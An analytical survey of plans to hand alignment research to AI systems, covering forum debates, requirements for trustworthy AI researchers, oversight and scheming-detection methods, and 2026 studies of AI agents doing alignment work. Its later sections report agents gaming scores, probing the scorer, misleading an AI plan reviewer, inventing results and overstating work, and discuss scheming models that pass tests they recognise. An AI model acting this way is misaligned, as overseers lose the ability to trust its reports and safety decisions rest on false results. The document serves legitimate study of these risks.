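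How much credit the moderate pessimist restores depends on why she thinks alignment is hard. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* stresses the quantity of work, a difficulty that AI labour directly addresses. Someone who means this by "hard" can be nearly certain that present methods will fail on a superintelligence and still give them substantial credit as groundwork. If the moderate pessimist raised h to 0.95 and kept her other numbers, her direct credit would fall to 59 people, but the plan would raise her total to 106.

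But the shortage of time that makes a handoff likely also makes it less likely to succeed. Extra researchers help little when each step has to wait for the one before, or when people still have to do some of the work. Leike told AXRP that to get a lot of work out of the system, he would want it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which could multiply research output by a hundred or a thousand. Even 99% might be too little for the careful company with a three-month lead, which needed at least 25 years' worth of human research. If people still had to do 1% of that research at their usual pace, their share alone would take the whole three months.

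More labour also helps less if people can't recognise a good answer. This became the main dispute in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the forum version of Leike's 2022 proposal. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also turn up proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that people can judge work in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions of what they study. He didn't think alignment had such definitions yet.

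Another commenter illustrated the worry with hypothetical numbers. Among all texts of a certain length, there might be 2^200 alignment proposals that would look promising to a human reviewer, of which only 2^100 would work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would almost never work. The commenter thought that choosing the ones that look even better would not close the gap, but that something else might.

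Paul Christiano replied that the same count would apply to proposals that people write, and would imply that almost all of them are persuasive but bad, which he thought was only partly true. He expected a better estimate from imagining that people had delegated the work to sociopathic humans. Wentworth answered that people who write a proposal can examine the thinking that produced it as well as the text. He thought an AI could more easily present convincing reasoning that it had not really followed.

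If Wentworth is right about this, s depends partly on k. Work that gives people good grounds to trust how an AI researcher reached its conclusions would let them judge its proposals on more than how they look. It would not help when an honest AI researcher is mistaken about its own proposal.

Leike accepted part of the objection. He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal without help, though he wasn't certain this would be true for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people who have AI help in finding flaws.

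The participants also disagreed about what other fields show. One pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, such as which attacks it must survive. Nobody has yet proved it secure. If alignment is similar, most of the work is learning how to judge answers, and a machine that produces a million candidate answers has done only the easy part. Christiano still thought recognising a good cipher was clearly easier than inventing one. He placed alignment between fields where checking is much easier than inventing and fields where it is not.

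Some pessimists think the plan fails before anyone has an answer to check. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* reports that Soares thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that significantly advances the field would itself be dangerous.

People who are more confident that alignment is hard probably also tend to think it is harder, so h and s are unlikely to vary independently across people. If, as a rule of thumb, s equals 1 − h, and p, k and a keep the moderate pessimist's values, the groundwork credit peaks at 0.053 when h is 0.5. It falls to 0.034 when h is 0.8 and to 0.010 when h is 0.95. On this assumption, the people who apply the steepest discount give groundwork the least credit. The exceptions are people who are sure that alignment is hard but think that enough good research would solve it. Greenblatt's published views put him closer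 to this group than to the strong pessimist.

### Small harms

The calculation so far has assumed that the work does no harm. The strong pessimist gains only 0.002 from the plan, so even a small harm matters to him. Suppose the work does damage equal to a hundredth of a researcher on the core problem, perhaps because it speeds up the development of more capable AI or makes people too confident in a handoff. That harm is five times his gain, and it lowers his total from 60 people to 54. If the harm were a tenth of a researcher, he would think the work very slightly worse than nothing.

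The moderate pessimist has less reason to worry about this harm. A harm of a hundredth lowers her total from 184 people to 178, and it would have to be nearly seven times as large to cancel her gain.

Two people can agree on the size of a harm and still disagree about whether to do the work. They may also struggle to agree on the size. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* describes a disagreement over whether alignment research is separate from research that makes AI more capable. If the two often aren't separate, some harm of this kind is hard to avoid.

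### What the model leaves out

The formula multiplies averages, so its total can be wrong when the terms depend on one another. Suppose the moderate pessimist thinks there is an even chance that alignment research will prove easy to check. She would put k at 0.9 and s at 0.7 if it does, and at 0.3 and 0.1 if it doesn't. Her averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the high values occur together, so the correct total is 199 people rather than the 184 the formula gives.

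Her beliefs about how much time there is could move the total in the other direction. Suppose she thinks that if time is short, a handoff has a 90% chance of happening and AI researchers have a 20% chance of success, and that if there is plenty of time, the chances are 50% and 60%. If she considers the two cases equally likely, the averages are again those in the table, but the correct total is 179.

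One belief can affect many of the inputs at once. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth looks for the smallest change to his own views that would make them resemble Christiano's. His best guess is that he would only need to believe that checking a solution is generally easy. When he adopts that belief and works through the consequences, most of his other views come to resemble Christiano's. He doesn't claim that Christiano would describe the disagreement this way. Still, his exercise suggests that people who disagree about p, k and s may be disagreeing about one thing, so three low numbers may not be three independent reasons for doubt.

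The model also uses one average k for very different kinds of work. Suppose half of the 600 researchers do work with a k of 1 and the other half with a k of 0.2. The moderate pessimist's average is still 0.6 and her total is still 184, but she should credit each person in the first half with 0.35 and each person in the second half with 0.26. If the second half also does some harm, the gap is wider. A funder choosing whom to hire next needs these separate figures and some idea of how much one more person would add to a field that already has hundreds.

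Two of the model's simplifications probably make groundwork look less valuable than it is. The first is that the model caps the credit for groundwork at the value of work on the core problem, even if everything goes well. But someone who helps make a hundred thousand AI researchers trustworthy might achieve far more than someone who works on the core problem alone. If the moderate pessimist thought successful groundwork was worth three times as much as work on the core problem, her total would be 265.

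The other simplification is that additionality lowers only the groundwork credit, although other people might also have done the directly valuable work. Applying the same 0.5 to both would give the moderate pessimist 72 people without the plan and 112 with it. Both figures are lower than the table's, but the plan would add more than half to her total instead of a little over a quarter.

### Which research gains and which loses

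A handoff plan can also change how a pessimist ranks research. In the model so far, a year of work on the core problem counts as 1, whether or not AI systems do the research later. But if AI systems solve the problem, they may replace or repeat much of the work people had already done on it.

In the extreme case, human work on the core problem is worthless whenever the handoff succeeds. The pessimist who trusts the plan gives the handoff at most a 72% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8), so a year on the core problem could be worth as little as 0.28 to her. That is less than half the 0.65 she assigns to a year on present systems, which reverses her ranking. The moderate pessimist's lowest figure for the core problem is 0.72, more than twice what she assigns to present work. The strong pessimist's is 0.99, about ten times what he assigns to it. The same plan could therefore persuade the first pessimist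 to change jobs, but not the other two.

In his first reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Christiano said that a significant part of his optimism came from building weak AI systems that help with alignment. He added that this was also a major reason his own research, much of which was theoretical, might turn out not to be relevant in the long term. He considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly.

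He still wanted people to do alignment research in advance, because he saw many ways delegating it could fail. AI systems might become dangerous before they were good enough at alignment to solve it. He thought it more realistic that they would be worse at some parts of the research, so human work on those parts would still matter even if AI systems did most of the rest. By Leike's figures, if AI systems do 99% of the tasks, the speed of the whole project depends on the 1% that people still do.

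Christiano also worried that people would struggle to tell whether automated researchers were making progress. People who have done a lot of alignment research are more likely to know what good work looks like, and so to be able to train an AI to do it. Some work on the core problem also raises the model's k and s. A theorist who works out how to recognise a good solution helps the automated researchers even if they later find a different solution from hers. They can more easily replace human work that only adds another candidate solution.

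Some research may also be hard to speed up because each result depends on the one before. Starting early gives people time to finish the first steps, so a much larger effort can build on them once AI labour is available. Christiano extended this argument to any preparation that people can already see will be needed later.

His remaining reason was that alignment may have no solution. If people learned this early and understood why, they could respond better, for instance by avoiding the dangerous kinds of AI. A handoff would give that warning too late if people had to build the AI researchers first.

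Christiano thought the best case for working directly on alignment was that it might be a great way to learn how to automate that work. He said researchers should still spend a significant fraction of their time on automating it.

Another commenter went further, giving about a 30% chance to the view that alignment work will matter most once models can do alignment research, because most of the danger comes after that point. On this view, people should focus on making as much progress as possible then, and put less into solving alignment now or reaching that point safely. This would raise the value of preparing to use AI researchers well, for example by deciding which problems to give them and how to judge their answers. It would not raise the value of prosaic safety work that only makes present models safer to use until then.

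## Which kinds of present work would make AI researchers more trustworthy?

The credit model used a single average for how much present work makes AI researchers more trustworthy, but that average covers very different projects. Some safety researchers teach chatbots to refuse requests for weapon recipes, and others teach AI agents to admit when they have skipped half of an experiment. Of these two, only the second makes an AI easier to rely on as a researcher.

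### What an AI researcher has to be like

Suppose a company asks an AI researcher whether an honesty test that works on today's model will also work on its successor, and the AI wrongly says yes. It might have been scheming and wanted the successor to pass. It might have run three of the ten planned checks and reported running all ten. It might not have really tried to find out, and instead written the sort of review that people tend to approve. Or it might have tried hard but lacked the judgement to see that the test measures the wrong thing.

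A trustworthy AI researcher therefore must not be scheming, must be truthful about its own work, must actually try on hard-to-check tasks, and must be competent at conceptual judgement. In their Redwood Research post on deference, Greenblatt and Stastny group these requirements differently but ask for all four. They guess that most of the difficulty is in getting AI systems to match top human experts safely for even a month, and less is in extending that to a decade.

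Failing any one requirement can ruin the research, so the chances multiply. If an AI had an independent 70% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all four about 24% of the time. Raising one of those chances to 90% would raise the overall chance to 31%, and raising all four would raise it to 66%. If one chance were 10% and the others 70%, raising the weakest to 30% would increase the overall chance seven times as much as raising one of the others to 90%. A pessimist should therefore look first for work on whichever requirement she thinks AI systems are least likely to meet, as long as somebody can make progress on it.

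Which requirement matters most may depend on the company. On the default path, Greenblatt and Stastny see somewhat more risk from AI researchers that lack alignment, wisdom or competence than from scheming, at least if companies hand over to fairly weak systems. For a company that tries hard and has months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. They also expect ruling out scheming to be most of the work in reaching, say, 95% confidence that a handoff will go well. Scheming also makes the other requirements harder to test, because a schemer would do well on any test it recognised.

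### Judging the work and judging the worker

People can decide whether to trust a piece of research by examining it or by examining whatever produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone who knows string theory can judge a new textbook on the subject by working through its claims, while other readers can ask about the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

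Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts Bob could make up a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. In another example, an employer can catch his programmer's honest mistakes but not bugs she hides. His checks are still good enough if he has separate grounds to think she isn't hiding any.

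The programmer's case shows how one kind of safety work can make another more useful. With evidence that an AI is not scheming, people reading its code or research papers have to catch only honest mistakes. This lowers the standard their reading has to meet, even though it doesn't improve their ability to read either one.

When people can't judge the research directly, they have to rely more on what they know about the AI. Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalisation, in which people use an AI's behaviour on work they can check to predict its behaviour on work they can't.

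### Training against overselling and cheating

A model learns to oversell when training rewards work for looking finished. One remedy is better grading. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest fixing the training tasks that models can cheat on, adding human oversight, and building better reward models, which score answers during training. They also suggest punishing cheating very heavily when graders can catch only a little of it.

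If a cheat scores one point more than honest work when nobody notices, and graders notice 5% of the time, honest work scores higher on average only if the penalty is more than 19 points. This works if the graders catch a fair sample of the cheating. If they always miss the same kind, the model can learn to use only that kind. Carlsmith cites Baker and colleagues (2025) as a warning. They trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, which hid the cheating without removing it.

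Developers could also assume that the model will cheat in training and try to change what it learns from cheating. They would start with a reasonably well-aligned model and tell it, only during training, to get the highest score it can, even by breaking the user's instructions. They would explain that training might otherwise wear away its good aims. They would hope that the model then cheats only because it was told to, and stops when they remove the instruction. Greenblatt and Stastny don't know how well this would work. The instruction might lead the model to discover more ways to cheat, and it would make the model more aware of its situation, which weakens later tests.

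Other researchers train models to report their own faults. OpenAI's confession method trains the same weights that do the main task, so it could in theory make the model worse at that task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is off during the main task, so training it cannot change how the model does that task. The paper also summarises a finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic that training models to be more honest in ordinary chat can improve their reports about themselves.

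This work bears most directly on truthfulness. It should carry over to an AI researcher as long as graders can catch at least some of its false reports, but it could fail on projects so long or subtle that graders catch almost no false reports. It also does little to make an AI try harder, unless the habit of not cheating spreads to tasks where nobody could detect cheating.

### Helping people judge what they could not judge alone

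Scalable oversight is the study of how people can use AI to judge work that they could not judge alone. They might split one hard judgement into many easier ones, listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides, or write down their standards for an AI to apply. They might also run a slow, careful evaluation, then train a faster AI to imitate its verdicts.

Better judgement helps people reject bad research. It also improves training, because graders who can tell a real attempt from a good imitation can reward the real one. Scalable oversight is therefore one of the few kinds of present work that could make an AI actually try on tasks that are hard to check.

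It could also raise the limit that checking puts on the careful company's speed. If checking a result takes a tenth of the time people need to produce it, the company can work at most ten times as fast as usual. Methods that reduced that fraction to a hundredth would raise the limit to 100 times, the minimum the company needed.

Carlsmith doubts that these methods can make up for every gap in ability. He finds it hard to imagine a large team of average online workers evaluating new research in string theory, however finely someone divides the task and however many AI debates they hear. Human experts might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman research. But early AI researchers would produce work at the level of top human experts, which he thinks is substantially easier to evaluate. A pessimist can agree with him and still expect scalable oversight to fail on a superintelligence.

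The methods could still fall short at the human level. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that some conceptual work takes about as long to check as to do, so people might need years, or at least many months, to verify a project that would take humans several years. They aren't sure that scalable oversight can greatly speed up this checking in every domain that matters.

### Testing behaviour where nobody can check the answer

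If people cannot judge an AI's work on the hardest problems, they can study how its behaviour changes as problems get harder. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. They train a model on level one and test it on level two, which gives them some evidence about how it would do on level three.

Greenblatt and Stastny would like a fuller version of this experiment. Researchers would vary the quality of oversight and the length of tasks in training, then plot the model's behaviour on longer tasks that are harder to check. If slightly worse oversight in training led to much worse behaviour, the good behaviour would seem to depend on people catching faults, and nobody should expect it to last where they can't. Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect clean measurements, but even a rough curve could show that a training method had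 only taught the model to please its graders.

The same research could show which training to avoid. Training can teach bad habits even when the grading is accurate. For example, a model that scored well whenever it kept more options open might learn to seek options even when they served no other goal. When people cannot grade research-like tasks well, it may be better to train on tasks that are less like research but that they can grade accurately, and rely on good habits to carry over. Making that choice sensibly requires knowing how habits carry over between tasks.

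People also need direct tests of hard-to-check work, and Greenblatt and Stastny describe several:

- Developers can ask an AI to make progress from scratch in a field that people understand better than alignment, after removing what is already known from its training data.
- They can ask it to reproduce research that nobody has published. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group, both have unpublished work that may resemble the hardest tasks they would hand over.
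- They can give it a great deal of computing power and ask for accurate forecasts, without ever having trained it to forecast. A good AI researcher should work out how to train a copy of itself for the job, and then weigh its copies' answers sensibly.
- They can leave it an easy chance to cheat and see whether it takes it.

Developers can run some very long tests. Suppose the AI systems will work for five months after the handoff, at 50 times human speed. A one-month trial would give them time for a project that would take people about four years, and developers would then have to extrapolate only to work five times as long. Finding out whether the project went well is harder, because people may need years to evaluate it.

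If a team keeps adjusting its training until the model passes its tests, the model may end up good only at passing those tests. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want developers to keep some very different tests in reserve and to prefer methods whose success they can explain. They think that designing good tests might be much of the difficulty of a handoff, even if the AI is not scheming and does not behave differently when it notices a test. They call for researchers to start building these tests.

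### Training for truth-seeking

People want AI systems to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so an AI trained on their judgements might just repeat their bad ideas. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer attributes this objection to John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI.

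Clymer answers that graders only have to recognise when an AI takes good steps towards the truth, such as spotting an important uncertainty or changing its mind appropriately after seeing new evidence. They don't have to know the truth themselves. They would use questions such as how student-loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control, to keep their own opinions out of the grading. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways and consult them as a parliament. If developers asked whether to release a new model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate before giving a joint answer.

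To test whether the training worked, developers could keep everything written after 2020 out of the training data. They would then check whether the agents forecast events better than people did and rediscovered the main results of major research fields. They could also check how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 the agents could rediscover.

This test depends much less than most others on what a reviewer finds persuasive. An agent that makes a discovery it had no access to can do research. But Clymer recognises that an agent can know the truth without reporting it. It might learn more than any economist about the minimum wage and then tell politicians what they want to hear. His plan therefore needs agents that are mostly earnest from the start and that keep one another earnest by watching for drift. He leaves ruling out scheming to other research.

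The test would also be expensive, since developers might have to train a large model from scratch on old data. Tests on unpublished research avoid that cost, but there is much less unpublished research to use.

One commenter argued that training an AI to look as if it updates its beliefs well will produce reports that look that way, and that telling the good ones from the bad will still take time and expertise. Someone replied that the training would also teach agents to find subtle mistakes in their own work, to the extent that people can identify such mistakes. Because of that condition, much of the critic's point still holds. Truth-seeking training could make an AI somewhat better than its graders at finding faults, but it has to start with faults the graders can see at least some of the time.

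### Using empirical research to automate the rest

Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical alignment research before conceptual research, and he distinguishes the two by how people evaluate the work rather than by how much thought it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions. Work is easiest to evaluate when people only need to check whether a number went up, such as a model's score on an honesty test.

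Conditions for empirical alignment research are also unusually good. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals far more freely than neuroscientists can with a brain. Alignment experiments can also run at computer speed, and they often need less computing power than capabilities research.

To test ways of judging AI research, automated researchers might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the model's help. They might put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether an AI debate helps people who missed the mistakes to find them. They could build a simulated civilisation, ask other AI systems to forecast its future, and run the simulation to check the forecasts. They could also observe models in a huge variety of situations and look for rules that predict when good behaviour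 breaks down.

Carlsmith argues that using such results to automate conceptual research is not circular. People don't have to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and they may not have to do much conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do it.

The plan is weakest at the last step, when people take methods that worked on questions with known answers and apply them to questions without known answers. Carlsmith hopes to narrow the gap between the two by using subjects such as analytic philosophy, where experts broadly agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the conclusions. Some of the gap will remain, and mistakes may do more harm on the questions without known answers, because cheating in the argument that a powerful system is safe might leave nobody able to try again, whereas cheating in ordinary AI research might waste a training run.

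People who think the last step can work should give substantial credit to present work that only makes AI systems trustworthy experimenters, for example by getting them to keep honest records and report failed runs. That work deserves much less credit from people who think the last step cannot work, because on their view the AI systems it helps would never be ready for the research that matters most.

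### Finding out whether an AI is scheming

People can learn little from the behaviour of a schemer that knows when they are watching, but they might learn more from interpretability. Carlsmith notes that if researchers could see what an AI was trying to do, they would have strong evidence about whether it was doing its best, even on work they could not evaluate. Less complete methods could also help, for instance by ruling out certain kinds of active deception. He cites Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced how a model worked backwards to choose a false answer, then altered the internal features involved to check their account. He thinks a huge amount of such research could plausibly help quite a lot.

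Greenblatt and Stastny list interpretability among their more ambitious proposals. They are less enthusiastic about training against internal signs of misalignment, which would work only if those signs still tracked misalignment while the model was being trained not to show them.

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know who is lying. Some therefore build models with a deliberate flaw, called model organisms after the animals that biologists study. Marks and colleagues (2025), for example, examined whether different auditing techniques could detect a language model's hidden objective.

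The value of such tests depends heavily on how closely the planted flaw resembles a real one. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that an AI is scheming, and their audit catches 90% of deliberately flawed models with no false alarms. If it catches real schemers just as often, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. If it catches only 40% of real schemers, a clean result lowers the chance to about 20%, and people who trusted the 90% figure would be badly overconfident. A flaw that researchers added with brief training may well be easier to find than one that developed over a long training run.

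Greenblatt and Stastny think scheming would probably be "not too bad to solve" if researchers had test cases that closely matched real scheming and could measure it almost perfectly. This is a reason to keep improving these model organisms. But even with equally good test cases, they think it might be hard to get AI systems to do well enough on the work these systems would take over. Better model organisms could therefore help a great deal with scheming and still leave AI researchers that don't try or have poor judgement.

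### Better conceptual judgement

An honest AI researcher that tries hard still needs good judgement about confusing questions. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training on tasks that need the same skills but are easy to score, such as forecasting or playing games in which the player is very unsure how the world works. Developers could also collect judgements from human experts, even in a hurry, and run experiments to find which training most improves conceptual work.

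AI systems might also learn some habits of thought more easily than people do. Developers could train a model across many subjects to change its mind by the right amount in response to new evidence. They could test a style of reasoning by checking what it would have predicted in past cases. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that an adversary might find such an open-minded reasoner easier to mislead, though they expect a solution exists. They worry less about overfitting with these reasoning skills than with alignment, because ability is easier to test and developers can aim for somewhat more ability than they need.

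Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, makes a related proposal in *Anti-slop interventions?* (2025). By "slop" he means AI output that looks good at first glance but is wrong. When he asked models from early 2025 to prove something new, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and with better models he only took longer to catch the error. Software can now check a formal proof, but no software can do the same for a safety strategy.

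Demski wants models to apply what they know wherever it matters, to prefer a valid argument to one that merely reaches the expected answer, and to recognise the limits of their knowledge. He also wants a model that reasons well about morality in conversation to use the same concepts when it writes code. He imagines a researcher discovering a method that makes models much better at all of this. If the researcher publishes it, a model two years later assesses its own safety proposals realistically. If not, the model argues superhumanly well for inadequate proposals, and people adopt them.

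One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is just a weak AI, so the cure for slop is to make AI more capable. On this view, the ability to form a correct understanding of any complex subject is the main thing that a dangerous superintelligence needs and present systems lack. Each day of progress for safety researchers would then bring the danger a day closer. A commenter more sympathetic to Demski had in mind work that advances abilities useful for safety by three days while advancing dangerous ones by one. Neither offered evidence for a particular ratio.

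Demski accepts that his proposal would almost surely speed up AI development. He thinks it could still be worthwhile, because a sloppy AI can excel at everything people can easily test, so that they learn to trust it, and then fail abruptly on something slightly different. He would much rather have an early AI that says "I don't know". But he agrees that this helps only if companies listen. If they would go ahead even when their own AI says that doing so is unsafe, he thinks it is a bad idea to give them almost any insight that makes AI more capable.

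### Work that earns little

Refusal tuning trains chat products to turn down harmful requests from the public. It can prevent misuse, but it does almost nothing to meet the four requirements. An AI researcher works for people its developer already trusts, and the danger is that it will give them wrong answers rather than help with harmful requests. Heavy refusal tuning could even hinder its work, for instance if it declined to help build a deceptive model for auditors to examine.

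Work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, deserves somewhat more attention. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that after testing ends, somebody could insert text that turns AI researchers against their users, and that the text could spread from one copy of the AI to another. Training models to follow instructions on short, easily checked tasks is also useful, but Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to succeed at that for their own reasons.

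Much of the more valuable work will be easier later. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's post guessed that a huge amount of well-executed prosaic research could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The participant was referring to research done around the time of the handoff, with powerful AI systems to experiment on. A critic replied that the reduction could not be that large, because the methods would probably succeed or fail together. Researchers today can still work out which tests and experiments will be worth running around the time of the handoff.

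The ratings in the table don't account for any harm the work does or for whether somebody would have done it anyway. None of the writers uses this scale. Where the last column names a writer, the rating is based on that writer's stated view of how much the work would help. "Inference" marks a rating based only on the mechanisms and weaknesses above.

| Kind of present work | Requirement it mainly serves | Groundwork value | Basis for the rating |
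|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for hard-to-check tasks | Actually trying, conceptual judgement | High | Greenblatt and Stastny |
| Study of how training generalises | Actually trying | High | Carlsmith; Greenblatt and Stastny |
| Models with deliberate flaws, and audits of them | Not scheming | High if the flaws resemble real ones, otherwise medium | Inference |
| Training against overselling and cheating | Truthfulness | Medium to high | Inference |
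| Scalable oversight | Actually trying, truthfulness | Medium to high | Inference |
| Training for better conceptual judgement, including work against slop | Conceptual judgement | Medium to high, with disputed harm | Inference |
| Interpretability | Not scheming | Medium, with a chance of much more | Carlsmith |
| Training for truth-seeking | Actually trying, conceptual judgement | Medium | Inference; Clymer would rate it higher |
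| Resistance to jailbreaks | Keeping all four after testing | Low to medium | Inference |
| Instruction-following on short, checkable tasks | Truthfulness, slightly | Low | Inference |
| Refusal tuning for chat products | None directly | Very low | Inference |

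## How far can AI systems be trusted with alignment research now?

AI agents can already do useful alignment research when they can use a score to check whether an idea works. In two studies that Anthropic published in 2026, agents beat human researchers at raising such scores. Agents that took on open research questions did nearly all the engineering, but experts rejected the agents' papers. Agents often overstate what they have done on hard tasks, which is most dangerous when a safety decision depends on work that nobody can check.

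### Learning from a weaker teacher

A company that trains an AI smarter than its own staff will have to teach it with judgements that are sometimes wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a small version of this problem. A weak language model labels training examples for a stronger one, and the agents look for ways to train the stronger model so that it ends up better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

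score = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 75% gets a score of 0.75.

The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments, shared results on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

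This comparison favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours in total, and they were adjusting existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test data partly served as practice data.

The methods' results on other tasks are a better guide to their value. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The coding score was still double what people had managed. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. That method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer on code.

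The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was one that had scored 0.78. It is therefore unclear from this trial whether the best method would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the trial up poorly, because they tried only a very simple way of asking the model for its preferences. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

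The agents gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents resubmitted their predictions with one changed and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. The researchers patched the set-up, and the agents found new tricks. Researchers usually catch shortcuts by testing on data that differs from the training data, but some of the tricks worked there too.

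People were able to find and disqualify these entries because they understood the methods. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect this to change if people keep rewarding agents only for results.

### Training away ten known faults

In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues made the score harder to game, and the agents' methods carried over better. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train ten faults out of small open models, including deception, reward hacking, hiding uncertainty, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and checked its scores on three to five public tests.

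A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 70% would have closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, even if it improved on all the others. The agents never saw the test questions.

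For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents did not know about. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original (4.5 times for deception). The methods reduced nearly all the faults when another AI held conversations designed to provoke them. Using several tests seems to have been important, since agents that worked on only one test did not find a method that generalised.

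The improvements were real but partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap. Some methods may also have made the models less useful. Scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check for lost ability would usually have missed a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. An AI researcher trained to be more honest might not be a better researcher if it also followed a tenth fewer of its instructions.

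Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea.

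Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault and reported the best, which also inflates their score, because the best of 150 noisy results usually overstates how well the method works. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability. With one round of feedback, the researchers might have fixed some of those ideas.

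Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But all of the agents began by reading what people had published, so this result doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, from a 2023 paper.

A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. The researchers reported none of the 39 methods. The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the system caught, and the researchers say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

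### Research questions without a score

Most research questions have no test for whether they have been answered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

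One paper, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model's tabular input data have changed in ways that might make the model unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and rented processors for experiments. The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the table paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

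The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and quickly gave up on the ambitious ones. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this reasoning "proof by example".

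The agents could ask another AI for reviews. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents were much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle that needed human help was a bug in the software running the agents, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

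Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. The agents tended to start with striking claims and later withdraw them. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, caught it. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was a bit like gaming the task. Even an agent that reports its experiments honestly can draw conclusions they don't support.

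Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent did find a real dataset, but it used up its model budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

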